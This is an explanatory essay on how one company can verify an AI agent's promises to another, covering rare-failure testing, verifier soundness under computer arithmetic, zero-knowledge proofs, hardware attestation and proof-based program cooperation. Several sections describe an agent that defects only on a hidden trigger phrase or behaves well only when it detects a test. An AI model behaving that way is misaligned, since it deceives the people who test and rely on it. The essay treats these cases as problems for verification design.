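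Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs. The tester alters the model so that it fails more often, then gives each failure less weight to correct for this. If the altered model fails once in 100 runs instead of once in a million, 300 runs are enough for a 95% chance of seeing a failure, and each failure counts as a ten-thousandth of one. But the altered model has to fail in the same ways as the original. If it rarely produces the failure that matters, the estimate can be far too low.

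It may also be possible to calculate the rate from the weights, without sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method that does this for simple networks, motivated partly by the problem of rare dangerous events. So far the method has good guarantees only for untrained networks.

### When somebody gains from a breach

All of this arithmetic assumes that the test cases come from the same distribution as the cases the agent will meet later. This assumption matters even when nobody is trying to cheat. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often twelve language models give answers that consume excessive resources, and the estimates varied substantially with the distribution of prompts.

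Suppose B's agent fails only in certain situations, which make up a share q of the test cases and are r times as common in use. Its failure rate in use is then rq. After 3,000 clean trials, A knows that q is probably below 0.1%, so in the vaccine deal it can accept an r of up to 2. If tests and use differ only by accident, r may stay within that limit. But a company that profits from a breach has a reason to make r as large as it can. For example, its agent might defect only when a message contains a certain ten-token phrase. Random tests would practically never include the phrase, but anyone who knows it could use it whenever a breach is profitable, raising the failure rate from one in a million in testing to 100% in those cases.

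The agent itself can have the same effect if it can tell a test from a real deal. Suppose A thinks there is a 1% chance that B's agent keeps its promises only when it appears to be under test. Such an agent would pass all 3,000 trials, as would an honest one, so a clean record gives A no reason to lower the 1%, however many trials of the same kind are added.

A can reduce the problem by choosing the test cases itself and hiding them among real deals. This works for ordinary parcels, where a test looks like a real delivery. For the vaccine, a realistic test has to put real vaccine at risk, or at least appear to, and the agent being tested may be able to check whether it does.

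Small deals depend much less on the assumption. With the original payoffs, A gains 2 each time B keeps its promise and loses 1 each time B breaks it. If A stops dealing with B after the first breach, it comes out ahead as long as B has kept its promise once, even if B's agent was waiting for the best moment to defect. With the vaccine, A loses 1,001 from a breach and needs 501 kept promises to make up for it. A few dozen clean trials are therefore reasonable grounds for a parcel deal, provided that B cannot suddenly raise the stakes.

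That reasoning covers one pair of companies. If a thousand companies use copies of the same model, a phrase that makes one copy defect probably works on all of them, so all thousand companies can have small losses on the same day.

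## Whether the verified network is the one that acts

A verifier examines a file of weights. To rely on B's promise, A also has to know that the computer in B's depot will behave as expected from that file, that B's company hasn't loaded a different file, and that the network's decisions control how the parcels move. The proof can be correct even if one of these conditions fails.

### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

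Verifiers usually prove properties of a network that calculates with real numbers. Most computers run networks in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of binary digits and rounds off the rest. Single precision keeps 24 digits, so between 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 and 2²⁵ it can represent only the even numbers. Take the sum

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴,

which equals 1. A computer working in single precision adds 1 to 16,777,216, rounds the result back down to 16,777,216, subtracts and gets 0. In double precision, which keeps 53 digits, it gets 1.

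The order of operations also matters, because a computer that subtracts before it adds gets 1 even in single precision. Graphics processors split long sums among many cores, and the order in which they combine the parts depends on the hardware, the software and how many inputs they process at once. A network can therefore give slightly different scores on two machines, or in two runs on the same machine.

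In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds cover the exact result, and practically sound if they cover every result the deployed network can produce. They built networks whose deployed behaviour differs from what verifiers had proved, and none of the verifiers they tested was practically sound. More precise verification doesn't help, because it still describes the exact network rather than the deployed one.

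Ordinary rounding is a minor problem for a small network with a comfortable margin. When a computer adds n numbers, in whatever order, the error is at most

(n − 1) × u × (the sum of their sizes),

where u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006, in single precision. With A's signature, the signing agent's score is the sum of three numbers whose sizes add up to at most 2.5. Rounding therefore changes the score by less than a millionth, while the proved minimum is 0.5. For the sum above, the same formula allows an error of about 4, and the actual error is 1. In a large network these limits grow from layer to layer and may soon exceed the margin.

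A more thorough remedy, which Szász and colleagues also mention, is fixed-point arithmetic. The computer stores every number as a whole number of small units, such as thousandths. Adding whole numbers is exact in any order, provided the results fit in the memory set aside for them. The rounding error after each multiplication has a known limit that a verifier can include in its bounds.

Fixed-point arithmetic also makes the number of inputs finite. If the signing agent measures temptation in thousandths, there are only 1,001 inputs from 0 to 1, and A can run them all. If each of the delivery network's three inputs has 1,000 possible values, there are a billion combinations, which a graphics processor could run in minutes for a network the size of ACAS Xu. For agents this small, running every input on the actual machine can replace the proof.

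B can also keep floating point and fix the execution environment, so that the chip, the software and the order of operations are always the same. Bound propagation is then sound for the deployed network if the verifier uses the same order and rounding. But B may need a new proof whenever it changes its graphics card or updates its software.

A can guard against errors in the verifier by asking for a proof that a simpler program can check. That program must also use the deployed network's arithmetic, or it will confirm a correct proof about a function that network doesn't compute.

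### Fixing a network without revealing it

If B lets A see the weights, A can run its own verifier and keep a copy for later comparison. B may have good reasons to refuse. A could use the weights of a bargaining network to work out the worst price B would accept. Weights can also leak information about the data B trained the network on.

A cryptographic commitment lets B fix the weights without showing them. B computes a short value from the weights file and a long random number, and sends A only that value. A good scheme is hiding, meaning A learns nothing about the weights from the value. Without the random number, A could guess a likely file, compute its value and compare. A good scheme is also binding, meaning B cannot find a second file that gives the same value. If B later reveals the file and the random number, A can recompute the value and confirm that nothing has changed.

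With a zero-knowledge proof, B can also show that the committed weights have some property without revealing anything else about them to A. Such proofs rely heavily on random checks that false claims almost always fail. For example, two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. Suppose B claims that two polynomials of degree one million are equal, and A picks a point at random from 10⁷⁶ possibilities. If the claim is false, the chance that the polynomials match at that point is less than 1 in 10⁶⁹. B can encode a neural network's matrices as polynomials and commit to them before it learns which point A will pick. It then masks the values it reveals with random numbers so that they disclose nothing about the weights.

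### PANDA

Zhong and colleagues apply this to the linear bounds of CROWN. Each operation inside a zero-knowledge proof costs far more than the same operation outside it, so their system, PANDA, leaves as much as possible outside:

1. A and B agree on the property, the input domain, and the number and size of the network's layers. Only the weights and biases stay private.
2. B runs CROWN on its own machine, in whole-number arithmetic, and records every matrix, line and limit.
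3. B commits to the weights and to this record.
4. B proves that each matrix in the record follows from the earlier ones, and that each line really does bound its neuron.
5. A checks these proofs against the commitments.

B only has to show that a ReLU's upper line meets the ReLU at both ends of the interval. The ReLU bends only upwards, so it cannot rise above the line in between. B also shows that the lower line passes through the origin with a slope of 0 or 1. Zhong and colleagues point out that a slightly different check would allow any slope from 0 to 1, which α-CROWN needs.

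S-shaped activation functions need four checks per line, because the gap between the line and the curve is smallest either at one of the interval's two ends or at one of at most two points where the line and the curve have the same slope. Telling A which of these equal-slope points lie inside the interval would reveal something about B's private limits, so PANDA uses conditions that B can prove without saying which case applies.

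| Network | Activation | B's time to prove | A's time to check | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander, 3 layers of 64 neurons | ReLU | 37 s | 1.5 s | 5 MB |
| Handwritten digits, 3 layers of 1,024 | ReLU | 102 s | 4.6 s | 9 MB |
| Handwritten digits, 4 layers of 1,024 | ReLU | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB |
| Handwritten digits, 4 layers of 1,024 | Tanh (S-shaped) | 334 s | 14.3 s | 32 MB |

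The largest networks have 2.9 million parameters. B needs about five minutes on one processor core to prove a property, and A can check the proof in about ten seconds. CROWN alone takes less than half a second, so secrecy adds a lot of computing time for B, but the delay is tolerable. An earlier system, FairProof, could handle only about 100 parameters because its proving time grew exponentially with the number of neurons.

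These tests covered small changes to a single input, but the same formula works for a box of any size. PANDA never splits a problem into cases, however, so its bounds will often be too loose over a wide domain. B could divide the domain into smaller boxes and supply a proof for each. For a network the size of the lunar lander's, proving 1,000 boxes would take B about ten hours on one core, and A could check all the proofs in 24 minutes.

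PANDA also has a rounding gap. It shows that B carried out the whole-number version of CROWN correctly, but Zhong and colleagues have not proved that the resulting bounds hold for the floating-point network, or even for its whole-number counterpart. In their tests, PANDA certified everything that CROWN did, and for ReLU networks at the usual precision the two sets of bounds differed by less than 0.3%. This difference hardly matters if the proved margin is large, but A should not accept a margin close to zero. According to Zhong and colleagues, a rival system, Azkaban, accounts for rounding rigorously, but its proofs take longer to produce and are much larger.

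The published code also omits the masking that hides the weights, so B could not yet use it to keep a network secret. Zhong and colleagues estimate that masking would increase the proving time by only a small factor.

### Computing the bounds jointly

In *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*, Song, Luan and colleagues (2026) present SecureCROWN, a method in which both companies take part in the calculation. Each splits its private numbers into two random-looking shares and gives one to the other company. A weight of 7 might become 52 and −45. To add two secret numbers, each company adds the shares it holds, and neither sum reveals the total until the two are combined. Multiplication also requires random numbers that a trusted dealer hands out in advance. At the end, B sends A its share of the lower limit on the score, and A adds its own share to get the limit.

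The calculation takes 0.1 to 200 seconds, depending on the network and the connection, and works only for fully connected ReLU networks. Its advantage over PANDA is that it hides A's question as well as B's weights, so A could test the situations it worries about most without telling B what they are.

But Song and colleagues assume that both parties follow the protocol and at most try to learn more than they should. B's company may have a financial reason to break it, and the result applies only to the weights that B enters. Nobody else can check the result afterwards. Anyone who has the commitment, including an arbitrator, can check PANDA's proofs, so PANDA suits a suspicious recipient better.

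### Certificates that rest on test data

Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs can also certify test results for a private model. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) examined nine published schemes for certifying properties such as accuracy or fairness, and found six at least partly vulnerable. The vulnerabilities came from the schemes' assumptions about the data, while the cryptography worked as intended.

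Many of these schemes prove a result on one fixed set of test data, and an auditor then takes that result as evidence of how the model will behave in use. That inference is unsafe if the company knew even part of the test data before it fixed its model. Some schemes also trust the training data the company supplies. In one experiment, a model with a certified accuracy of over 99% was right in less than 30% of new cases from the same source. Standard statistical comparisons of the training and test data usually found nothing wrong.

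Luck and colleagues repair this by changing the order of events. The company first commits to its model, the auditor then draws fresh test data, and only after that does the company prove its result. If n is the number of test cases and δ the tolerance, the probability of a wrong verdict is at most

2e^(−2nδ²).

With 10,000 cases and δ = 0.02, this is about 0.0007, and a model that passes has a true error rate at most 0.04 above the agreed limit. The auditor needs new data for each audit, because the company may have learned the old data during the previous one.

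A promise that B has proved for a whole input domain is much less exposed to this problem, because the proof uses no test cases that B could learn in advance. When A has only test results, as with most agents built on language models, B must commit to its model before A chooses the tests. Otherwise the 1,501 clean trials that the vaccine deal requires are not good evidence that B will keep its promise.

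### Which network made today's decision

To know that the committed network is the one loading the vans, A needs evidence about each decision.

The most direct evidence is a zero-knowledge proof that the committed network produced the decision. In Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, the statement to prove is

f(x) − y = 0,

where the input x and the output y are public and the weights of f stay private. As Luck and colleagues explain, the proof must also show that these weights are the ones behind the earlier commitment. Otherwise B would show only that some network gives this answer, and for almost any answer such a network exists.

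Checking a proof of this kind is quick, but producing it takes much more computation than the decision itself. *TeleSparse* (Maheri, Haddadi and Davidson, 2025) reduces this computation by removing many of the network's weights and rescaling others to keep the numbers inside the network in a narrow range. For instance, doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Together, the two changes cut memory use by 67% and proving time by 46%, while accuracy fell by about 1%.

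Removing weights changes the function, however, so a property that B proved for the original network may not hold for the reduced one. B should make all these changes first, then use a single fixed-point network for the verification, the commitment and the daily work. This would also remove the mismatch between a proof that assumes real numbers and a network that runs in computer arithmetic.

Replay is cheaper. An auditor runs the network again on recorded inputs and compares the answers. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, derives a limit on how often an agent that passes n such checks can depart from the declared model:

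1 − α^(1/n).

With α = 0.05 this is the formula for a clean test record, so about 1,500 matching replays would bring the limit down to 0.2%. The auditor needs the weights, so both companies have to trust it. The network also has to give the same answer each time it receives the same input. Zhou tested nine models from seven providers and found that their consistency in repeating answers varied by a factor of 5.8. With such models the auditor must allow for some differences, and B could hide a substitution among them. A small fixed-point network always gives the same answer to the same input, and it runs fast enough for the auditor to replay every decision.

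If the auditor replays only some decisions, the average in Zhou's formula can mislead A, because B would make the switch on the day when it pays most. A penalty helps here. With the standard payoffs, B gains T − R = 2 by leaving A's parcels behind after A has carried B's. If the auditor checks a share r of decisions and B pays F when caught, cheating does not pay as long as

rF > 2.

If one decision in ten is reviewed, the penalty F has to exceed 20. Someone also has to be able to collect it, and the replay happens after the decision, when the vaccine may already have spoiled.

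### Hardware attestation

Attestation relies on a chip to report which network is running. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software and data in a protected area of memory and signs it with a key that A can trace to the manufacturer. A compares the fingerprint with that of the network it has approved. A also sends a fresh random number that the report must include, so that B can't reuse an old report.

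Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, built a system called Omega that does this for agents on AMD processors and NVIDIA H100 graphics processors. Its reports cover the agent's code, its model and the other components that influence it. A separate protected machine for each agent takes about 18 seconds to start, so Omega puts many agents on one machine and measures only the parts that have changed. It then runs about as fast as an unprotected system. Attestation is therefore the most practical of these methods for a large language model. (Omega can also block individual actions, which is a different kind of safeguard.)

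In return, A has to trust AMD, NVIDIA and Omega's own software. Bodea and colleagues assume that a component keeps behaving as measured once it has passed inspection. Omega does not defend against physical attacks, leaks through side channels such as timing, or attempts to shut the system down. They designed it for customers who distrust the operator of a distant data centre. In the delivery deal, the party with a motive to cheat may own the machine and have physical access to it, so physical attacks matter more. B could reassure A by renting the machine from a cloud company that has no stake in the deal.

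| Method | Cost | What A has to trust | When A learns of a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of each decision | High for B, low for A | The cryptography and the program that checks the proofs | Before it accepts the decision |
| Replay | One extra run per decision checked | The auditor and the records | Afterwards |
| Attestation | Low once the machine is running | The chip makers, the platform's software and whoever has the machine | When it asks for a report |

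A proof of each decision seems practical for B's delivery network, since the network is tiny and a van needs only a few dozen decisions a day. An agent that makes thousands of bids an hour would probably need attestation or replay instead.

### Acting by other means

None of these methods prevents B's company from acting without the network. An employee can take A's parcels off the van, or the company can bid 150 from a second account while the agent keeps its promise never to exceed 100.

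Many agents built on language models can also pick up new tools on their own while they run, which gives them new ways to act. Zhou points out that neither the program nor the model changes when this happens, so an attestation that covers only those two still matches. Zhou proposes a certificate that includes a fingerprint of every tool the agent may use. Adding a tool invalidates the certificate until a person or organisation approves the change. If a tool's code is secret, however, the fingerprint covers only its public description, and the supplier could change what the tool does without changing that description. Zhou also shows that when agents pass work along a chain, one agent that nobody can check undermines the guarantee for every agent after it.

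A list of approved tools also can't cover everything a company might do. It is better to restrict what B needs in order to act. For example, the shared account for spare parts could pay only for bids that come with a proof that the committed network made them. B could still run other networks, but none of them could spend the money.

The reader who disagreed with Leskelä may have had something like this in mind when suggesting that an agent could bind itself through a blockchain. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that a blockchain runs a program on many computers that have to agree on the result, so no single owner can alter it. Blockchains don't keep data secret by default, but a zero-knowledge proof would let the program check B's bids without access to the weights.

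This works well for money and data, which a program can withhold, but less well for parcels, because a program cannot stop someone from picking one up.

Verification also works better for promises not to do something than for promises to do something. If B's company switches the agent off, the agent keeps its promise never to bid above 100 but breaks its promise to carry A's parcels. B can make up for this with a deposit that it loses unless A's customers sign for their parcels. A then relies on the deposit for much of the assurance that the proof was supposed to provide, although a smaller deposit may be enough if the proof has already ruled out most other ways to fail.

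### False inputs

Allen and colleagues distinguish the integrity of a computation from the integrity of its data. A service that feeds outside data to a program can show that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it is raining.

B's promise applies only when the van is at least a fifth empty, so if B's company falsely enters the van as full, the network can output "leave" without violating the property. A proof of the decision, a replay and an attestation would all still confirm that the right network produced that output. This may well be the easiest way to break a verified promise, since it requires neither a second network nor an attack on the cryptography.

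A can detect false values for the inputs it knows. Because a proof of a decision makes the inputs public, A would notice if the signing agent had received s = 0 on a day when A had signed. A cannot check the free space in B's van this way. A could require a sensor that signs its readings, but a signature shows only which sensor produced a reading, and someone could still block the sensor. It is usually safer to base the promise on facts both companies can see, such as how many of B's parcels A has delivered that week.

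Some inputs are inherently private to B, such as the temptation x in the signing agent. With the cap at 1, the agent cooperates at every level of temptation, so B gains nothing by misreporting it. B's promise is therefore more reliable if the property holds for every value of the inputs that B controls.

### Retraining and ageing cryptography

B will want to retrain its network as streets and prices change. The new weights need a new commitment, and the old proof does not cover them. The deal can continue if the companies agree that the shared account will accept any network whose commitment comes with a valid proof of the same property. If one box is enough to cover the domain, a new proof for a network the size of the lunar lander's takes 37 seconds, so B could retrain every night.

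The cryptography may also weaken over time. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies have moved their own switch to those standards forward to the first half of 2027.

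A commitment binds B only while nobody can find a second file that matches it. PANDA's commitments depend on an elliptic curve, and attestation reports depend on digital signatures. The announcement doesn't list the weak algorithms, so A cannot tell from it whether either is affected.

This risk is small for a deal that ends next week, but if a deal lasts years, the companies should agree in advance how B will move to a newer scheme. B would commit to the same weights again under the new scheme and prove that the two commitments match. It has to do this while the old scheme is still secure, because once someone can break it, the old commitment is no longer evidence of which network B originally chose.

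## Promises that depend on the other agent's promise

If both vans set off at the same moment, A earns more by leaving B's parcels in the depot, even if A can completely verify B's promise. B would therefore be foolish to promise unconditionally to carry A's parcels. Each would rather promise "I will carry yours if you carry mine".

Most useful promises depend on the other agent's promise. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives contracts as an example, since each party commits to honour the contract on condition that the other does. Another example is a shop's promise to match any competitor's price.

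Two such promises seem circular. A and B both keep their word if both vans carry or if neither does, so the promises alone don't determine which happens. And if each agent has to work out what the other will do before it decides, neither can decide.

### Programs that compare their texts

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives a solution for agents that are computer programs. In a program game, each company submits a program that decides for it. Each program takes the other's full text as input and outputs an action, and the companies get the usual payoffs for those actions. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither company could earn more by switching programs while the other keeps its own.

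Two programs that always leave the other's parcels form one equilibrium. In another, both companies submit this program:

if the other program's text is the same as mine, carry; otherwise, leave.

Each van carries the other company's parcels, and each company gets 3. If B submits anything else, the texts differ and A's program doesn't carry B's parcels, so B gets at most 1. Neither company can gain by switching programs, even though they play only once and no court enforces the deal. This avoids the circularity because a program can compare two texts without predicting what either program will do.

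The arrangement is fragile because any difference between the programs' text ends the cooperation. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that even adding a comment to one program, which doesn't change what it does, is enough. The companies would have to agree on every character of the programs in advance. Two networks trained separately would practically never match, even if they made identical decisions. A program could carry a list of acceptable partners, but somebody would have to work out beforehand which ones belong on it.

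### A program that looks for a proof

A more flexible program examines what the other program does. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call theirs DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". A's copy works as follows:

1. Read B's program.
2. Go through every text of up to k characters and check whether it is a valid proof that B's program carries when it faces this one.
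3. If one is, carry. If none is, leave.

This program carries only after proving that the other side does too, so nobody can exploit it as long as its proof system proves only true statements. It leaves when it faces a program that always leaves, because it finds no proof. If the other program always carries and k is large enough, it finds a proof and carries.

Two copies of the program both cooperate once k, the limit on proof length, is large enough. This outcome is harder to predict, because A's program cooperates if it can prove that B's cooperates, which depends on whether B's can prove that A's cooperates, and so on. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen. After five minutes' discussion, around 95% guessed that both programs would reach the limit without finding a proof, and so defect.

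The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. Write □C for the statement "C has a proof". The theorem applies to any proof system that includes ordinary arithmetic:

if the system can prove □C → C, then it can prove C.

By Löb's theorem, even a reliable system, one that proves only true statements, can prove □C → C only if it can also prove C.

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself, which logicians can construct by encoding sentences as numbers. Let Ψ be the sentence "if this sentence has a proof, then C", and assume that the system can prove □C → C.

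1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that Ψ has one.
2. Putting Ψ together with the fact that Ψ has a proof gives a proof of C.
3. By assumption, if C has a proof, then C is true.
4. So if Ψ has a proof, C is true. That is exactly what Ψ means, so these steps prove Ψ.
5. Since Ψ now has a proof, C is true.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues apply this to two programs that search for proofs of any length. Let a be the statement "A's program carries" and b the statement "B's program carries".

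1. From the two programs' texts, □b → a and □a → b.
2. So if a and b both have proofs, both programs carry.
3. A proof of "a and b" contains a proof of each.
4. So □(a and b) → (a and b).
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove "a and b". Each program finds a proof and carries.

The result depends on which action needs the proof. Critch and colleagues also study a program that carries unless it can prove that the other leaves. By the same argument, two copies of this program prove that both will leave, and both do, even though the program sounds friendlier. They also show that a program can look for a proof of the weaker statement "if I carry, the other carries", which is the simplest form of the conditional promise. Two such programs cooperate with each other, and one also cooperates with a DUPOC.

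Two proof-based programs can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, whereas programs that compare each other's text would fail to find a match. According to Barasz and colleagues, the two programs can also use different proof systems, provided that both systems can prove everything provable in some common system strong enough for the argument.

### What changes when proofs have a length limit

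A program that searches forever for a proof never loads a van, so a practical program must limit its search to proofs of at most k characters. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for this case. Suppose the proof system can prove, for all large k, that if C has a proof of at most k characters, then C is true. Then, for every k above some threshold, C has a proof of at most k characters.

Nobody has a useful figure for the threshold, and *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) lists the size of k as an open problem. Critch and colleagues also assumed that their proof system could check its own proofs efficiently. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) replaces this assumption with a theorem about one specific system, and its argument has been checked by computer.

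Trying every possible text is not feasible, because with 100 possible characters there are 10¹⁰⁰ texts of 50 characters. Critch and colleagues answer that their argument works for any search order, so a program can try a known proof first and finish in a fraction of a second. B could therefore send the proof with its program, and A's program would only have to check it.

A limit on proof length causes more trouble when a program has to prove that another program's search will fail. This matters if A wants to carry only for partners whose cooperation depends on A's own. Barasz and colleagues designed a program, PrudentBot, that also requires a proof that the other program would not carry for an agent that never carries for others. If the other program searches for proofs, PrudentBot has to prove that this search finds nothing, and it uses a stronger proof system to do so.

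Such a proof may not fit within a length limit. Duclaux and colleagues show why with a program that searches, within a limit, for a proof that it will leave. It carries if it finds one and leaves otherwise. It can't find one, because it would then carry and the proof would be false, so it leaves. A proof that the search failed would also show that the program leaves, so the search would have found it if it fit within the limit. Proving that a search failed can therefore take a longer proof than the search allowed.

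### Running the other program

A's program could run B's to see what it does, but if B's program starts by running A's, neither ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this loop by adding randomness. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without running the other agent's program. Otherwise, it simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response.

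When two such programs meet, A's runs B's, which runs A's, and so on until one of them carries without running the other. Each earlier program in the chain then copies the one it ran, so both vans carry. With ε = 0.01, the chain is 100 programs long on average. A company that always leaves would earn only 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04 on average, because A carries for it one time in a hundred, compared with 3 for cooperating.

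| A's program | Against an exact copy | Against a rewritten copy | Against one that always leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares texts | Both carry | Both leave | Both leave |
| Looks for a proof, with a large k | Both carry | Both carry | Both leave |
| Runs the other program | Both carry | Both carry | A carries with probability ε |

In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld shows that if one company submits a program that looks for proofs and the other submits one that simulates, the two programs still form a cooperative equilibrium. Simulation has limits in more complicated deals. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025), Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that without a shared source of random numbers, simulating programs cannot reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can.

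Simulating a network is much easier than proving something about it, but each run covers only one input. A simulation is good evidence only if B's network receives exactly the same input as in the real deal, since any difference would let it carry in the simulation and leave in the real deal.

### What carries over to neural networks

The theory assumes that each agent has the other's exact code. B may refuse to show its weights, although a system like PANDA could prove a property without revealing them. Reading the weights is also a problem, because if two networks take each other's weights as input, at least one of them must have at least as many inputs as weights. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) observe in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* that successful networks are usually far larger than their inputs, and they knew of no project that had trained general-purpose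 networks to play this way.

The agents also need proof systems with enough in common, but network verifiers mostly return a verdict or a numerical limit. One could turn a verifier's calculation into a formal proof, because it consists of a finite number of additions, multiplications and comparisons, but verifiers don't yet do this routinely. Accepting the verdict alone would be risky for A's program, because DUPOC is safe from exploitation only if its proof system never proves anything false, and some verifiers have reported false properties as proved.

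The proofs also have to fit within a length limit. If B's network keeps its promise but no proof of this fits, A's program treats B as a defector. Critch and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it rewards agents whose cooperation is easy to verify. The limit gives B another reason to use a small network trained for verification.

Löb's theorem helps when the programs themselves search for proofs, because a proof that both will cooperate can then cause them to cooperate. The most serious mismatch is that a network verifier proves limits on a fixed function, such as the signing agent's formula, whose output doesn't depend on whether anything has a proof. Löb's theorem therefore doesn't apply to it. The theorem could apply to ordinary software that surrounds the network and searches for proofs, but the argument would then be about that software.

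### Certificates in place of mutual proof

The signing agent receives the other side's promise as an input, which suggests a simpler solution. Each company publishes a certificate containing a cryptographic commitment to its network and a proof that this network carries the other company's parcels whenever its input s is 1, regardless of its other inputs. Ordinary software sets s to 1 if the other company has published a valid certificate of this kind, and to 0 otherwise. Each network does not carry the other company's parcels when s is 0.

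Neither proof refers to the other. B's verifier only has to prove what B's network does when s is 1, and it can do so before A's network exists. A's software then checks B's proof without predicting the value of B's s.

If both companies have certificates, both networks receive s = 1 and both vans carry. If B has no certificate, A's network receives s = 0 and leaves, so B gets at most 1. B therefore cannot gain by going without a certificate, and the same is true of A. If each company actually uses its certified network and the agreed software, this is a program equilibrium. It resembles Tennenholtz's comparison of texts, but the companies' networks can be completely different because they have to agree only on what counts as a certificate.

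Going first is also fairly safe. If A publishes its certificate and B never does, A's network leaves B's parcels behind, and A is no worse off than without a deal. The danger is that a message gets lost. If A's certificate reaches B but B's never reaches A, B's van carries A's parcels, A's van doesn't carry B's, and B gets 0. B could wait for a receipt, but then A can't be sure that the receipt arrived. If any message can get lost, no number of receipts can make both sides certain. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem. A shared record such as a blockchain avoids most of this problem, because the companies can agree that the certificates take effect only if both are on the record by noon.

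Certificates don't settle who chooses the terms. A could publish a certificate proving that it will carry one parcel for every two that B carries. B then has to accept those terms or publish different ones and risk having no deal.

An agent that proves its promise may also reveal private information. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes two countries close to war. Letting inspectors confirm that one country's army is strong would also show them the army's weak point, so that country refuses and the two fight. The paper proves that agents could avoid such losses if they could reveal private information only to agents that have made a matching commitment, but it says that current systems cannot do this in general. A zero-knowledge proof would solve part of the problem by confirming the army's strength without revealing its weak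 point.

### Cooperating with similar policies

Agents may need far less information than a certificate contains. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues let each agent see only a single number measuring how much the two policies differ. An agent that cooperates with similar policies and defects against different ones gives the other agent a reason to stay similar.

In their main example, each policy is a threshold θ. The agent cooperates if the difference it observes is at most θ, where

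observed difference = |θ₁ − θ₂| + noise,

and the noise is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent. If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate. Suppose agent 1 lowers its threshold to 0.9. The difference is now 0.1 plus noise, so agent 1 cooperates 80% of the time and agent 2 cooperates 90% of the time. With the payoffs in the example, defecting always adds 1 to an agent's own payoff, and the other's cooperation is worth 3. Agent 1 therefore gains 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and loses 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. Lowering the threshold doesn't pay.

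For the delivery companies it would pay. Their temptation payoff is 5 instead of 4, and the same change gives agent 1

0.8 × 0.9 × 3 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 5 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 1 = 3.08,

which is more than the 3 it gets from full cooperation. A measure that tripled the difference between the thresholds before adding the noise would make the change unprofitable again. Whether similarity supports cooperation thus depends on how quickly the measure responds to a small betrayal, compared with what the betrayal earns.

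Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues also trained neural networks to cooperate in this way. The networks played a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each action is a function and an agent can cooperate to any degree. If both players fully cooperated, each received −1, and if both fully defected, each received −5. The researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random networks. They then trained two networks against each other, updating each in turn to improve its own payoff.

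| Training | Runs | Outcome | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the first stage | 28 | Partial cooperation in 26 | −2.77 |
| Without it | 26 | Players generally defected | −5.26 |

The result is encouraging because the networks learned a conditional policy without reading each other's weights. But they unlearned much of their cooperation in the second stage, after cooperating almost fully at the end of the first. The experiment also supplied an accurate measure of how much the networks differed. In a real deal, B would try to look similar and still defect, so A would need a measure that B cannot manipulate. The companies might ask a trusted third party to compare the networks. A verifier could also prove an upper limit on how far the two networks' scores differ over an input domain.

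### How much each agent has to see

Duclaux and colleagues studied cases between total secrecy and full access to the other program's code. They used eight simple programs, including DUPOC, its mirror image, and programs that always cooperate or always defect. Each program receives a signal giving the probability that it faces each of the eight. It cooperates if the programs it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least α, which they call its caution. They varied transparency from 0, where the signal reveals nothing, to 1, where it identifies the other program exactly.

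They calculated all the equilibria for each of 101 levels of transparency and nine levels of caution. They also simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs became more common.

| Caution α | Lowest transparency with full cooperation |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14, or 0.07 when the signal reflects similarity of code |
| 0.8 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 1 |

With a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. The exact figures apply only to these eight programs and to the payoffs the researchers chose. Some outcomes also depend on an unsolved question about the length of proofs. When the researchers assumed the opposite answer, full cooperation still appeared at high transparency, but without a single threshold. The vaccine deal, for which A needs a probability of 0.998,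 probably requires nearly full transparency.

One of their theorems matters more for verification than these figures. If each company can change what its program does without changing what the other company sees, the stable outcomes are the same as if neither saw anything, so both defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This applies when A sees only test results, because B can change its network's answers on any input that A did not test. A proof removes this freedom, but only for the inputs it covers.

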